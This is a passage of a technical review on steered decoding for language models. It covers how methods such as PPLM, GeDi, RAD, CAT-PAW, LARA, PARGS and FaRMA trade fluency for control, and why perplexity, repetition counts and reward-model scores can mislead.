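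The largest contradiction between perplexity and human ratings is for GeDi, which had the highest perplexity in the toxicity comparison. Krause and colleagues had people rate linguistic quality from 1 to 4, using 100 texts per version. The version of GeDi they recommend scored 3.44, compared with 3.23 for unsteered GPT-2 XL, possibly because raters marked down insults even in well-written text. When GeDi steered text toward a topic, quality fell most for business, from 3.44 to 3.21, while relevance to the topic rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5. Quality fell by 0.05 points for each of the other three topics.

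The two studies used different decoding methods. Krause and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, because GeDi's filter makes the distribution more peaked and would have given it an unfair advantage under sampling. Liu and colleagues sampled, so unlikely tokens were sometimes chosen. The figure of 60 and the good ratings may both be accurate for the decoding method used in each study.

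### What each measure misses

Like greedy decoding, beam search can lower perplexity by producing loops. When Pascual and colleagues used beam search instead of sampling, perplexity dropped from 58.4 to 9.8, and 46.5% of the four-token sequences were repeats. In their news test, the journalists' articles had a perplexity of 15.2 and GPT-2's had 8.8, so the better writing scored as less fluent. According to *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026), current decoding methods still cause repetitive loops.

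In one of Ahmed's samples, generated at λ = 0.4, TinyLlama wrote about rain on the skin, salt on the lips and sand between the toes, then repeated these phrases until it reached the length limit. The perplexity was 1.4, lower than the 1.9 of the unsteered story from the same prompt, which was coherent.

A high perplexity is ambiguous too. Steering makes the model write text it would otherwise be unlikely to write, and such text has a higher perplexity even when it is good. A few extreme values can also dominate an average. Liu and colleagues reported an average perplexity of 142 for PPLM on positive sentiment, which they attributed to occasional texts with extremely high values. Most of the texts may have been fine. The median, or the share of texts above some limit, would show whether they were.

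Counting repeated sequences catches loops that score well on perplexity, but it doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. In the story test, one of the methods compared with Keyword2Text had a repetition rate of only 1.6% but a perplexity of 127.8, and readers preferred Keyword2Text. The count also needs to be compared with an unsteered baseline that uses the same decoding. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without steering, Qwen3-8B, a recent model, repeats 36% of its four-token sequences when it always takes the most likely token.

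Dividing the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in a text by the text's length gives a measure of variety. A string of random words would score almost perfectly. In PPLM's sentiment test, the score for three-token sequences stayed at 0.86 while the fluency rating fell. GeDi more than doubled perplexity but lowered the score for two-token sequences only from 0.85 to 0.84. The score also depends on how much text is measured. Dathathri and colleagues point out that one of their baselines scored higher partly because they had fewer samples of it.

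Some studies measure fluency with a classifier that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It detects broken syntax, which perplexity may not distinguish from an unusual subject. But if it scores one sentence at a time, it cannot detect that the sentences don't belong together. At λ = 0.6, for example, TinyLlama wrote a kitchen scene in which a character says the grammatical sentence "You're welcome" more than 20 times in a row.

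Human ratings come closest to measuring what matters, but they depend on what raters are asked and how long the text is. People who judge only fluency may accept a smooth sentence that has nothing to do with the one before it, so Liu and colleagues asked separately whether a continuation followed logically. Their texts, like those of Deng and Raffel, were at most 20 tokens long. Such tests cannot detect text that starts repeating itself at token 60, so these studies may underestimate the loss in longer text. Some evidence supports this. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Brumley and colleagues found that one form of activation steering harms fluency when it acts over several steps.

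The same survey of earlier findings shows why exam scores can't replace reading the text. Panickssery and colleagues found that mild activation steering lowered a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. With strong steering, both GPT-4 and human readers rated the model's open-ended writing lower.

Many recent studies have a language model rate the text, which is cheap enough to do for every setting in a sweep. The meaning of the score depends on the model's instructions. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering*, GPT-4o was told to rate grammar, logical flow, readability and freedom from repetition, and to ignore the content, so a well-written answer to the wrong question could get full marks. A judge that looks only for the content can miss a loss of fluency. In *Steerable by Design*, the judge still found the desired concept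 in text that was no longer coherent language.

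## Why does strong steering make text unnatural, and what limits the damage?

Lowering λ makes steered text more natural but also weakens the steering. A good remedy would undo some of the damage without weakening the steering. Whether one exists depends on what made the text unnatural, and there can be several causes at once.

### Unlikely tokens

At any step, most tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense as the next word. The advantage a token gets from its signal grows exponentially with the steering strength λ, so as λ increases, a nonsensical token with a high signal eventually becomes more likely than every sensible one. The usual remedy is to use the signal only to choose among tokens that are already plausible under the base model, such as its k most likely ones.

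In RAD's toxicity results, this cut-off matters more when steering is strong. Considering 50 tokens per step instead of 20 raised perplexity by about 4 points at λ = 10 but by nearly 13 at λ = 300, with almost no difference in toxicity at either weight. The extra 8 or so points presumably arise because stronger steering selects more tokens from further down the list. The shorter list therefore kept the text more fluent with almost no loss of control, but made the wording less varied.

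SyRuP, which steers chatbots towards obeying their system prompts, also depends on a cut-off. Kim and colleagues tested it on Multifaceted-Bench, a set of 921 requests whose system prompts describe the kind of answer a particular user wants. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for that request. With k = 10, a weight of 0.05 on the reward model and a weight of 2 on the prompt contrast, SyRuP raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 3.25 to 3.95 and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 3.91 to 4.32. Kim and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on the smaller model:

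| Reward weight λ (k = 10) | Score | Candidates k (λ = 0.05) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.95 | 3 | 3.90 |
| 0.05 | 3.96 | 5 | 3.93 |
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 10 | 3.96 |
| 0.20 | 3.60 | 20 | 3.94 |
| 0.50 | 2.15 | 50 | 3.92 |
| 1.00 | 1.42 | 100 | 3.89 |

The number of candidates hardly matters at this low reward weight, because SyRuP rarely chooses a low-ranked one. About 10% of the tokens it chose were not ranked first by the base model or either signal, and the base model ranked even these between second and third on average. At a higher reward weight, λ = 0.5, the answers were much worse than those of the unsteered model, even with only ten candidates per step.

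Ten candidates are still too many when the base model gives one token nearly all the probability. After "the United States of", almost every token except "America" is wrong, but a decoder with k fixed at ten keeps nine others. A relative cut-off would be safer here. If a decoder keeps only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top one, no λ can make it choose a token whose surprisal is more than ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats above that of the likeliest. But a decoder that chose a token at this limit at every step would have ten times the perplexity of one that always chose the likeliest token.

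### Attributes in the wrong place

Weighted decoding adds its steering signal at every step, even though a cheerful paragraph consists mostly of words that are not cheerful, such as "the" and "was" and the words that state plain facts. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) blame the loss of fluency on this.

In one experiment, PPLM was steered towards military topics from the opening "The potato". At a low strength, it wrote about the potato's popularity in Europe. At twice that strength, it wrote that the Chinese government was launching a "massive anti-pest attack". At three times the strength, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon broke down into "war war for war". Just before the text started to go wrong, the base model's most likely next words were ones like "vegetables", "crops"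 and "plants". None of them had anything to do with the military, so the steering could only promote words that fit poorly.

Their remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies λ by a factor f that changes from step to step:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid x) + \lambda\, f(x)\, s(v), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x)$$

W is a list of words typical of the attribute, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.01, the weight is a fifth of λ where the listed words have a total probability of 0.002, and three times λ where they have 0.03. In the potato example, the model steered by CAT-PAW wrote "major crops" and mentioned the British navy a sentence later, where "army" and "navy" were already among the base model's candidates for the next word. When the goal is to avoid toxicity, the list contains toxic words, so the steering is strong where the model is likely to swear and close to zero elsewhere.

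Gu and colleagues added CAT-PAW to four existing methods, with GPT-2 Medium as the base model. In the sentiment test, they steered towards positive text from two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They measured positivity as the average probability that a classifier gave to the text being positive, and fitted a straight line to perplexity against positivity. The first two columns of numbers show how many points perplexity rose for each extra percentage point of positivity. The other columns compare each version at its best setting, with fluency rated by people from 1 to 5.

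| Method | Cost, fixed λ | Cost, CAT-PAW | Positivity, fixed λ | Positivity, CAT-PAW | Fluency, fixed λ | Fluency, CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 1.37 | 0.57 | 53.1% | 57.5% | 2.73 | 3.03 |
| GeDi | 0.82 | 0.36 | 55.2% | 60.5% | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| DExperts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 64.7% | 64.9% | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| FUDGE | 0.72 | 0.18 | 52.3% | 58.4% | 3.20 | 3.25 |

CAT-PAW improved both control and fluency here, though the gains for DExperts at its best setting were tiny. It also reduced PPLM's toxicity from 50% to 44% and its perplexity from 30.6 to 21.9, averaged over all the strengths tested. The unsteered model's perplexity was 19.6. With CAT-PAW, DExperts at its best setting became slightly more toxic, at 31% instead of 29%, but people rated its text more fluent.

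The evidence is narrower than the table suggests, because the sentiment and toxicity tests each used only two openings. The topic test was broader, with six topics and five openings, but it measured control by counting words from the topic lists. CAT-PAW strengthens the steering where those words are likely, so this measure may overstate its control. People who judged the military texts found smaller gains. With PPLM, relevance rose from 41% to 43% and fluency from 3.54 to 3.63. Many military words, such as "company" and "tank", also have civilian meanings, so they can strengthen the steering when the text isn't about the military.

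Gu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict how relevant the next token would be to the attribute. The network improved on a fixed λ in most comparisons but usually did no better than the word list, perhaps because its automatically generated training labels were noisy. Neither the network nor the word list suits an attribute like clickbait, which depends on the whole text rather than on particular words.

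Another way to choose positions is to steer only where the base model is uncertain. Several continuations fit at such points, so a sensible one with the desired attribute is more likely to exist. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Fei and colleagues (2025), called uncertainty-aware nudging. When the probability of the base model's top token is low, a smaller model already trained to be helpful and harmless supplies the next few words, and then the base model continues. According to Lin and Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that a small number of these nudges considerably improved a large model's behaviour while leaving most of its text alone.

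Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, needs no second language model. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the whole next-token distribution. After "The soup was", with the probabilities in the earlier example, the entropy is 1.07 nats. If one token had a probability of 0.99 and another had the remaining 0.01, the entropy would be 0.06 nats. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO uses the gradient of a reward model to pick a token likely to raise the reward and inserts it. The base model then continues the text until the next uncertain point. GGRO generates several passages this way and keeps the one with the highest reward.

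Lin and Zhang cite SEA, which uses reward gradients to change the logits directly, as a warning against steering everywhere. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SEA reduced the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers from 54% to 42% and raised scores on two reasoning tests. But helpfulness, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 8.03 to 7.34, and they report that SEA's text is often incoherent. GGRO matched or beat earlier methods overall.

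This does not prove that choosing positions makes the difference. ARGS steers every token, and in the same tests it raised helpfulness slightly, to 8.12, and improved safety and reasoning. GGRO also has the advantage of choosing among several drafts of each passage. And a rule that steers only where the model is uncertain can miss an insult that the model predicts with high probability. CAT-PAW would steer strongly at that point, while GGRO would not steer at all.

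### Text unlike the signal's training data

A classifier trained on ordinary text can be accurate on such text and still give absurd scores to strings that nobody would write. Strong steering tends to produce such strings, because a nonsensical string with an undeserved high score beats a sensible one with an accurate score. Dathathri and colleagues warned that PPLM, left unchecked, would quickly produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They were drawing a comparison with image recognition, where researchers had made meaningless pictures that classifiers labelled with great confidence.

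PPLM therefore penalises distance from the base model while it adjusts the stored history. It adds the KL divergence between the new and the original next-token distributions to the quantity it optimises, with a coefficient of 0.01. This favours changes that make the attribute more likely without disturbing the other predictions much. After the adjustment, PPLM also takes a weighted geometric mean of the steered distribution p̃ and the original p:

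$$q(v) \propto \tilde p(v)^{\gamma}\, p(v)^{1-\gamma}$$

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of γ from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. If steering has multiplied the odds of one word over another by 1,000, γ = 0.9 reduces that factor to about 500 and γ = 0.8 to about 250.

In weighted decoding, the geometric mean would be nothing more than a smaller λ. There p̃ is proportional to p e^(λs), so

$$q(v) \propto \bigl(p(v)\, e^{\lambda s(v)}\bigr)^{\gamma}\, p(v)^{1-\gamma} = p(v)\, e^{\gamma \lambda s(v)}$$

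With γ = 0.9, taking the geometric mean is the same as reducing λ by 10%. PPLM changes the probabilities in a more complicated way, but the geometric mean still shrinks every change in log-odds by the same proportion, so it gives up some control for fluency.

Dathathri and colleagues report no test that separates the effects of these safeguards, so it is hard to say how much each one helps. With both in place, average fluency ratings still fell by 0.21 points for topics and 0.75 for sentiment. The settings may help explain the larger loss. For sentiment, PPLM took ten steps of size 0.03 for each token, compared with three steps of size 0.01 for topics, and mixed in less of the original distribution.

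A different approach is to change the scorer so that it has no opinion about tokens it knows nothing about. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, do this with a cheaper version of RAD. Their reward model splits each score into a baseline for the prefix and an adjustment for the next token:

$$r(xv) = b(x) + \Delta(v \mid x)$$

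For any prefix, the training texts contain only one or a few next tokens out of tens of thousands. The data don't determine the adjustments for the other tokens, so some could be high by accident. During training, Troshin and colleagues therefore also draw a random token at each position and penalise the square of its adjustment, which pulls the adjustments of unfamiliar tokens towards zero. The baseline is the same for every candidate and cancels in the softmax, so steering doesn't change the relative probabilities of two tokens whose adjustments are both zero.

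In the toxicity test with k = 20, the penalty slightly improved perplexity at a comparable level of toxicity. But a very strong penalty would reduce every adjustment to zero and turn off the steering.

Splitting the score also saves computation. The rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every possible next token. RAD runs its reward model separately for each candidate token, so it can in principle produce any pattern of rewards in the table. The model that splits the score computes one vector for the prefix and compares it with a stored vector for each token. This fills a whole row in one run, but the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed the length of the vectors.

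That limit would matter if, for example, a text could mention certain people but not others, because whether a surname was acceptable would depend on the first name before it. With enough names, no low-rank table can get all the combinations right. For toxicity and sentiment, though, Troshin and colleagues found that RAD's reward table already had a low rank. Their model, which needs less computation and was trained to imitate RAD's scores, gave about the same balance of toxicity and fluency and did slightly better than RAD on sentiment.

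The penalty also lowered the rank of the more efficient model's table, and the paper suggests that this may explain the better fluency. A lower-rank table is built from fewer patterns, so it is less able to give a single cell an oddly high score.

Another way to limit the damage is to avoid giving the classifier unnatural text to score. In *BEAMR* (Landsman, Chen and Zaidi, 2022), the base model generates several short continuations using a form of beam search that encourages variety. A classifier scores each one, and the method samples a continuation according to its likelihood plus a bonus for the attribute, then repeats the process from the new prefix. The classifier therefore scores only phrases that are likely under the base model, and it scores several words at once instead of a prefix that ends in a single candidate token.

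BEAMR's text is fluent, but the classifier has nothing to choose from if all the continuations have the wrong attribute. Landsman and colleagues tested this with openings that GPT-2 always continued positively, steering towards negative text:

| Method | Continuations still positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 100% | 28.9 |
| BEAMR | 73% | 23.5 |
| DExperts | 38% | 45.2 |
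| BEAMR with a negative base model | 28% | 53.3 |

The last version replaces GPT-2 with the negative expert from DExperts, a model fine-tuned on negative text. This restores control but loses fluency, so BEAMR still seems to trade one for the other here. Beam search also accounts for part of BEAMR's low perplexity, because it selects likely text with or without steering. In a small study with human judges, BEAMR's negative texts were more fluent than those of DExperts and GeDi, but both of those methods steered better.

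Steering reduces fluency less when the openings constrain the model less. When steering neutral openings towards positive text, BEAMR and DExperts both succeeded 95% of the time, but BEAMR's perplexity was 19.6 and DExperts' was 47.6. Landsman and colleagues also used BEAMR to make English translations of Spanish conversations more formal, and it beat FUDGE on both accuracy and formality.

### Repetition that feeds on itself

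Every token that steering puts into the text becomes part of the prefix for the next one. If a word is slightly out of place, the base model has to continue an odd sentence, and its predictions become less reliable. When steering keeps boosting the same words, the text often gets stuck repeating them, because language models tend to give a word a higher probability once it has appeared.

Steering multiplies odds that repetition has already raised. As an invented example, suppose steering multiplies the odds of "experiment" by 20, and the base model gives the word a probability of 1% at first, 5% after one appearance and 20% after two. The steered probabilities are then 17%, 51% and 83%. PPLM's samples show how suddenly text can become repetitive. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" towards science at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.04, PPLM wrote complete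 sentences about molecular structure, though the physics was doubtful. At 0.05, it wrote one sensible sentence and then repeated "experiment" until the end. At 0.1, the repetition began after seven words.

The PPLM paper suggests either lowering the steering strength or switching the steering off after a while. In its examples, PPLM steered only the first 20 tokens and left the rest to the base model. With the same opening and strength as before, a text that had collapsed into "experiment experiment experiment" now went on in full sentences. It still made little sense, describing an experiment that measures how easily food turns into a drug, because the base model was continuing from a strange beginning.

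A fixed limit of 20 tokens is imprecise, because the text may establish the topic long before then or not at all. Keyword2Text is more precise because it drops each target word once it appears, but repetition can still occur before then because related words keep getting a bonus.

Switching off steering toward a target word or topic loses little control, since the text already contains what the user wanted. But a toxicity filter that stops after 20 tokens leaves the rest of the text unprotected.

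Dathathri and colleagues made two other changes for word lists. They wanted a listed word to appear at least once, not at every step, so PPLM makes smaller updates where such a word is unlikely. It also shifts the stored vectors of only the last five tokens, which they found made the text more fluent. For sentiment, they shifted the vectors of all earlier tokens.

CAT-PAW could in principle make repetitive loops worse, because once "army" has appeared, military words become more likely, which makes the rule steer harder. The measurements show little sign of this. For PPLM on military topics, the share of distinct two-token sequences, averaged over the strengths tested, was 0.75 with CAT-PAW and 0.76 without it. However, the texts were only 50 tokens long, so loops had little time to develop.

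### Different ways of splitting words

Deng and Raffel suspected that RAD steered LLaMA less well than GPT-2 because their reward model and LLaMA split text into different tokens. For example, suppose the base model builds "hopeless" from two tokens, "hope" and "less", while the reward model has a single token for the whole word. The token "hope" would then never begin the word "hopeless" in the reward model's training data. When the base model generates "hope" as the first half of "hopeless", the reward model would score it as hopeful text. A reward model with the same tokens as the base model would have been trained on both uses of "hope" and would give it a more moderate score.

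Correcting such errors should improve both control and fluency, since a wrong score helps neither. The simplest way is to build the reward model from a small, related model that uses the same tokens as the base model. Troshin and colleagues did this with TinyLLaMA for LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. SyRuP avoids the problem because its reward model works on the base model's own internal vectors, but it needs a new reward model for every base model. BEAMR's classifier receives whole phrases as plain text, so it can split them into tokens in its own way.

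It is unclear how much harm the mismatch does, because the LLaMA tests by Troshin and colleagues compare two kinds of reward model rather than matched and mismatched tokens. Larger models may also just be harder for a small reward model to steer.

### One weight for every prompt

A steering strength that works for one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another. Dathathri and colleagues tried PPLM on odd combinations, such as an article about pizza steered towards space. They had to raise the strength to two or three times its usual value before the topic came through. Some of the results were readable, but the pizza article repeated the topic word, describing a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space".

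Modest steering weights transfer better to new models and tasks. Kim and colleagues chose SyRuP's settings on a fifth of Multifaceted-Bench, using their smallest model, and kept them for every other model and test. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, SyRuP raised the share of prompts with every instruction followed from 32% to 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 65% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. The settings worked less well in long Chinese conversations, where SyRuP followed more individual instructions than the unsteered model but managed fewer unbroken runs of successful turns.

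Instead of guessing a weight, one can state the result one wants and calculate the weight that achieves it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this for chatbots that should be helpful without causing harm. Their method, LARA, uses a reward r for helpfulness and a separate cost c for harmfulness. The user sets a budget for the average cost, and LARA looks for the most helpful distribution that stays within the budget and close to the base model. The solution is a tilted distribution with a combined reward:

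$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\lambda\,[\,r(y) - \mu\, c(y)\,]}$$

Here μ is the amount of helpfulness that offsets one unit of harm. Raising μ can never raise the expected harm under this distribution, so a simple search can find the right value by raising μ when the average harm is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give two answers. One has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0. At λ = 1, the probability of the harmful answer is

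$$\frac{e^{2-\mu}}{e^{2-\mu} + e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\mu - 1}}$$

With μ = 0, it is 73%. To meet a budget of 10%, e^(μ−1) has to be 9, so μ = 1 + ln 9 ≈ 3.2.

For real prompts, LARA samples several answers from the base model for each prompt in a small calibration set and scores them for helpfulness (r) and harm (c). To test a value of μ, it weights each answer by e^(λ(r − μc)) and computes the average harm score. It can reuse the same answers for every value, so the search takes little compute. The decoder then uses r − μc as its reward and otherwise works as before.

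LARA gives up some helpfulness to meet the harm budget, but the user decides how much harm is acceptable instead of tuning a penalty by trial and error. It only partly solves the problem with fixed weights, because it finds one penalty for the whole set of prompts and the budget applies to their average. If 20% of answers to medical questions are harmful and no answers about recipes are, an equal mix of the two meets a budget of 10%. The user must also still choose the overall steering weight λ.

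CAT-PAW comes closer to using a separate weight for every prompt, because its factor f depends on the text so far. A similar search could also set λ, for instance by finding the largest value that keeps the KL divergence at each step below a limit. In the soup example, a limit of 0.68 nats would give λ = 4. At a step where all the candidates have nearly the same signal, a much larger weight would be harmless.

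LARA's calculation also concerns complete answers, so it applies directly to methods such as best-of-n, which score finished texts. Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated weight as a principled heuristic when it is used in a token-by-token decoder, because such decoders don't sample exactly from the tilted distribution and so may exceed the budget. The calibration can also be off if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n with the calibrated reward gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the base model unchanged.

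## Why can guidance drift when its signal is nearly right?

A reward model that ranks finished answers well can still score unfinished ones inaccurately, and a token-by-token decoder has only unfinished answers to score until the last step. Even when the scores are nearly right for every prefix, small errors can add up over a long text and move it away from the target. Choosing a better λ does not fix either problem.

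### Scores for unfinished answers

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on full answers, like the one in ARGS, may give a prefix any score at all. Suppose we write the reward of an answer with T tokens as a sum of rewards for the single tokens:

$$r(y) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Preference data compare only finished answers, so they constrain an answer's total reward but not how it is divided among the tokens. For example, a three-token answer with a total reward of 6 could have token rewards of 2, 2 and 2, or of 10, −7 and 3. The training loss is the same in both cases, but the first token scores 2 in one and 10 in the other, and the first two tokens together score 4 and 3.

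In their extreme case, the reward model scores every unfinished answer 0 and assigns the whole reward at the last token. This model ranks finished answers perfectly, so further training on the same comparisons would not change it. During decoding, though, all candidates have the same score until the last token, and equal scores cancel in the softmax. The base model therefore writes the first 99 tokens of a 100-token answer without guidance, whatever the value of λ, and the reward model affects only the hundredth. By contrast, the tilted distribution generally differs from the base model's starting at the first token. In the earlier A/B example, it gives B a probability of 90% instead of 50%.

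The proof is about what training allows, and a real network may behave better. Rashid and colleagues ran a small check with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest, in equal groups, to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is close to chance. These figures are rough because there were at most ten pairs per length, and people may also be guessing when they see a quarter of a summary. ARGS earned higher rewards than the unsteered model in the tests below, so its prefix scores must carry some information.

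At one point the paper groups RAD with ARGS, but the argument does not apply to RAD, whose training loss covers every prefix.

### Prefixes that inherit a label

The repair, called PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes directly. It cuts the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ to the same length i, treats the first as the winner, and maximises

$$\log \sigma\bigl(r(y^+_{1:i}) - r(y^-_{1:i})\bigr)$$

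for many different lengths. FUDGE does something similar when it gives every prefix the label of its full text. The inherited label can be unfair to a particular prefix, since a bad answer may have a good opening, but over many pairs it turns into a probability. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ of the gap between two prefix scores equals the probability that an answer with the first opening beats an answer with the second. If answers that begin with "Sure" win 70% of their comparisons with answers that begin with "Sorry", the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The score is then no longer arbitrary.

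PARGS still does not match any single policy that reinforcement learning would produce. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each next token. For every length i, the prefix rewards define a tilted distribution of their own:

$$\pi_i(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)} \quad \text{for prefixes } x \text{ of length } i$$

PARGS gives token v a probability proportional to π_i(xv)/π_{i−1}(x). If these distributions came from a single policy, removing the last token from texts sampled from π_i would give the distribution π_{i−1}, but it usually doesn't.

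Suppose the base model finds A and B equally likely as the first token, and both have a prefix reward of 0. After A, every second token leads to a reward of 0. After B, the reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At λ = 1, guidance weights each text's probability by e raised to its reward. This gives B a probability of 50% among one-token texts. Among two-token texts, those starting with B have (e + e⁻¹)/2 ≈ 1.54 times the weight of those starting with A, so B's probability is 61%. PARGS uses the 50% for the first token and applies the two-token rewards only to the second.

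Making the lengths agree would require a sum over all continuations, which nobody can compute. Rashid and colleagues argue that no length is more correct than another, and they accept the mismatch so that the decoder can run in practice.

They compared PARGS with ARGS, controlled decoding, PPO and DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, fine-tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-2 Large wrote the summaries, Llama 2 7B answered questions in a dialogue test, and Zephyr-7B answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a varied collection of instructions. A separate reward model for full answers scored 100 answers per method, with these averages:

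| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS did best among the methods that leave the base model unchanged and generate only one answer. On summaries it matched PPO, and with GPT-4 as the judge it beat ARGS in 73% of comparisons. In dialogue, its lead over ARGS and controlled decoding was small enough to be noise, and it beat DPO in only 27% of GPT-4's comparisons, with 14% ties.

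Part of PARGS's gain over ARGS on summaries comes from sampling, because PARGS samples tokens while ARGS always took the top-scoring one. A greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06 on summaries and matched ARGS in dialogue at −0.97. Training on prefixes did not prevent over-steering. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, the average reward rose from 3.35 at λ = 1 to 3.88 at λ = 2, then fell to 2.65 at λ = 2.5.

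### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by most of the same team, shows that PARGS can give a low score to the prefix that leads to the best answer, because the score depends on which continuations happen to be in the data. Suppose the best answer and two poor ones share an opening, while a mediocre answer opens differently. In the data, the best answer beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the poor ones. The shared opening has won only one of three comparisons, so PARGS learns to score it 0.69 lower than the other opening (ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69) and steers away from it.

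Controlled decoding has a similar weakness because it scores a prefix by the average reward of the continuations the base model tends to write. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Their average rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours the second, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

Their alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the best answer that could follow it. It does not search for that answer. Instead it trains the scorer to satisfy a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

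$$V(x) = \max_v V(xv)$$

Applying this condition repeatedly until the text ends gives the reward of the best completion. Training alternates between steps on ordinary preference pairs of full answers and steps that reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix can score higher than the prefixes of the best answer.

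Whether this is the right target depends on λ. The soft value from the exact rule approaches the average reward as λ goes to zero and the best possible reward as λ grows without limit. In the example with 6 and −6, the soft value of the risky prefix reaches 4 at λ ≈ 0.34. The safe prefix should score higher below that weight, as it does in controlled decoding, and the risky prefix should score higher above it, as it does in FaRMA.

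But FaRMA's score doesn't account for the probability of the best completion, which may be extremely low. In the A/B example, an acceptable text can follow either token, so both score 1 and the decoder picks A half the time, just as blocking does. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this distortion remains even with a perfect verifier, a scorer that always correctly identifies whether a prefix can still lead to a valid text. If a string of three binary digits must contain a 0 and the base model gives all strings equal probability, 110 comes up twice as often as any other valid string, because the verifier forces a 0 after "11".

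FaRMA's average reward for summaries generated with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for controlled decoding. PPO also scored 2.05, and DPO scored 2.08. In dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. FaRMA's answers to the same dialogue prompt overlapped less with one another than the unsteered model's did.

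FaRMA wrote 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while the other three steered decoders took about half an hour. It scores the whole vocabulary in one run, which also makes it practical to compute the maximum over next tokens during training. The comparison is unfair to controlled decoding, because Rashid and colleagues used a version that scores ten candidates separately, whereas Mudgal and colleagues' scorer needs a single run. FaRMA also differs from PARGS in architecture and training rule, so it is unclear from the results which difference raised the reward.

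### Small errors over many tokens

Suppose the scorer estimates the right quantity, W, which is the average of e^(λr) over the ways the base model might finish the text. Its estimate, Ŵ, is off by a factor of at most 1 + ε for any prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this error can push the output from the target.

Their example has three tokens, a, b and c, which the base model always finds equally likely. A text is acceptable if it contains no c. The target distribution therefore consists of random strings of a and b, with each token appearing half the time. With h tokens written out of H and no c so far, the exact value is

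$$W(x) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{H-h}$$

because each remaining token avoids c with probability 2/3. The estimate Ŵ is exact except when the last token is a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. At every step the decoder then picks a with probability

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{(1+\varepsilon) + 1} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, this is 1.05/2.05, or 51.2% instead of 50%. The table compares the excess with the standard deviation expected by chance, which is √H/2 for H flips of a fair coin.

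| Tokens | a's in target | a's when steered | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 51.2 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 512 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,122 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.78 |

At 1,000 tokens the excess is smaller than the typical chance variation, but at 10,000 it is about 2.4 standard deviations. The last column gives the distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. At a distance of 0.78, someone who sees one text can correctly guess which distribution it came from 89% of the time. The excess grows in proportion to H and the chance variation in proportion to √H, so the distance grows like ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

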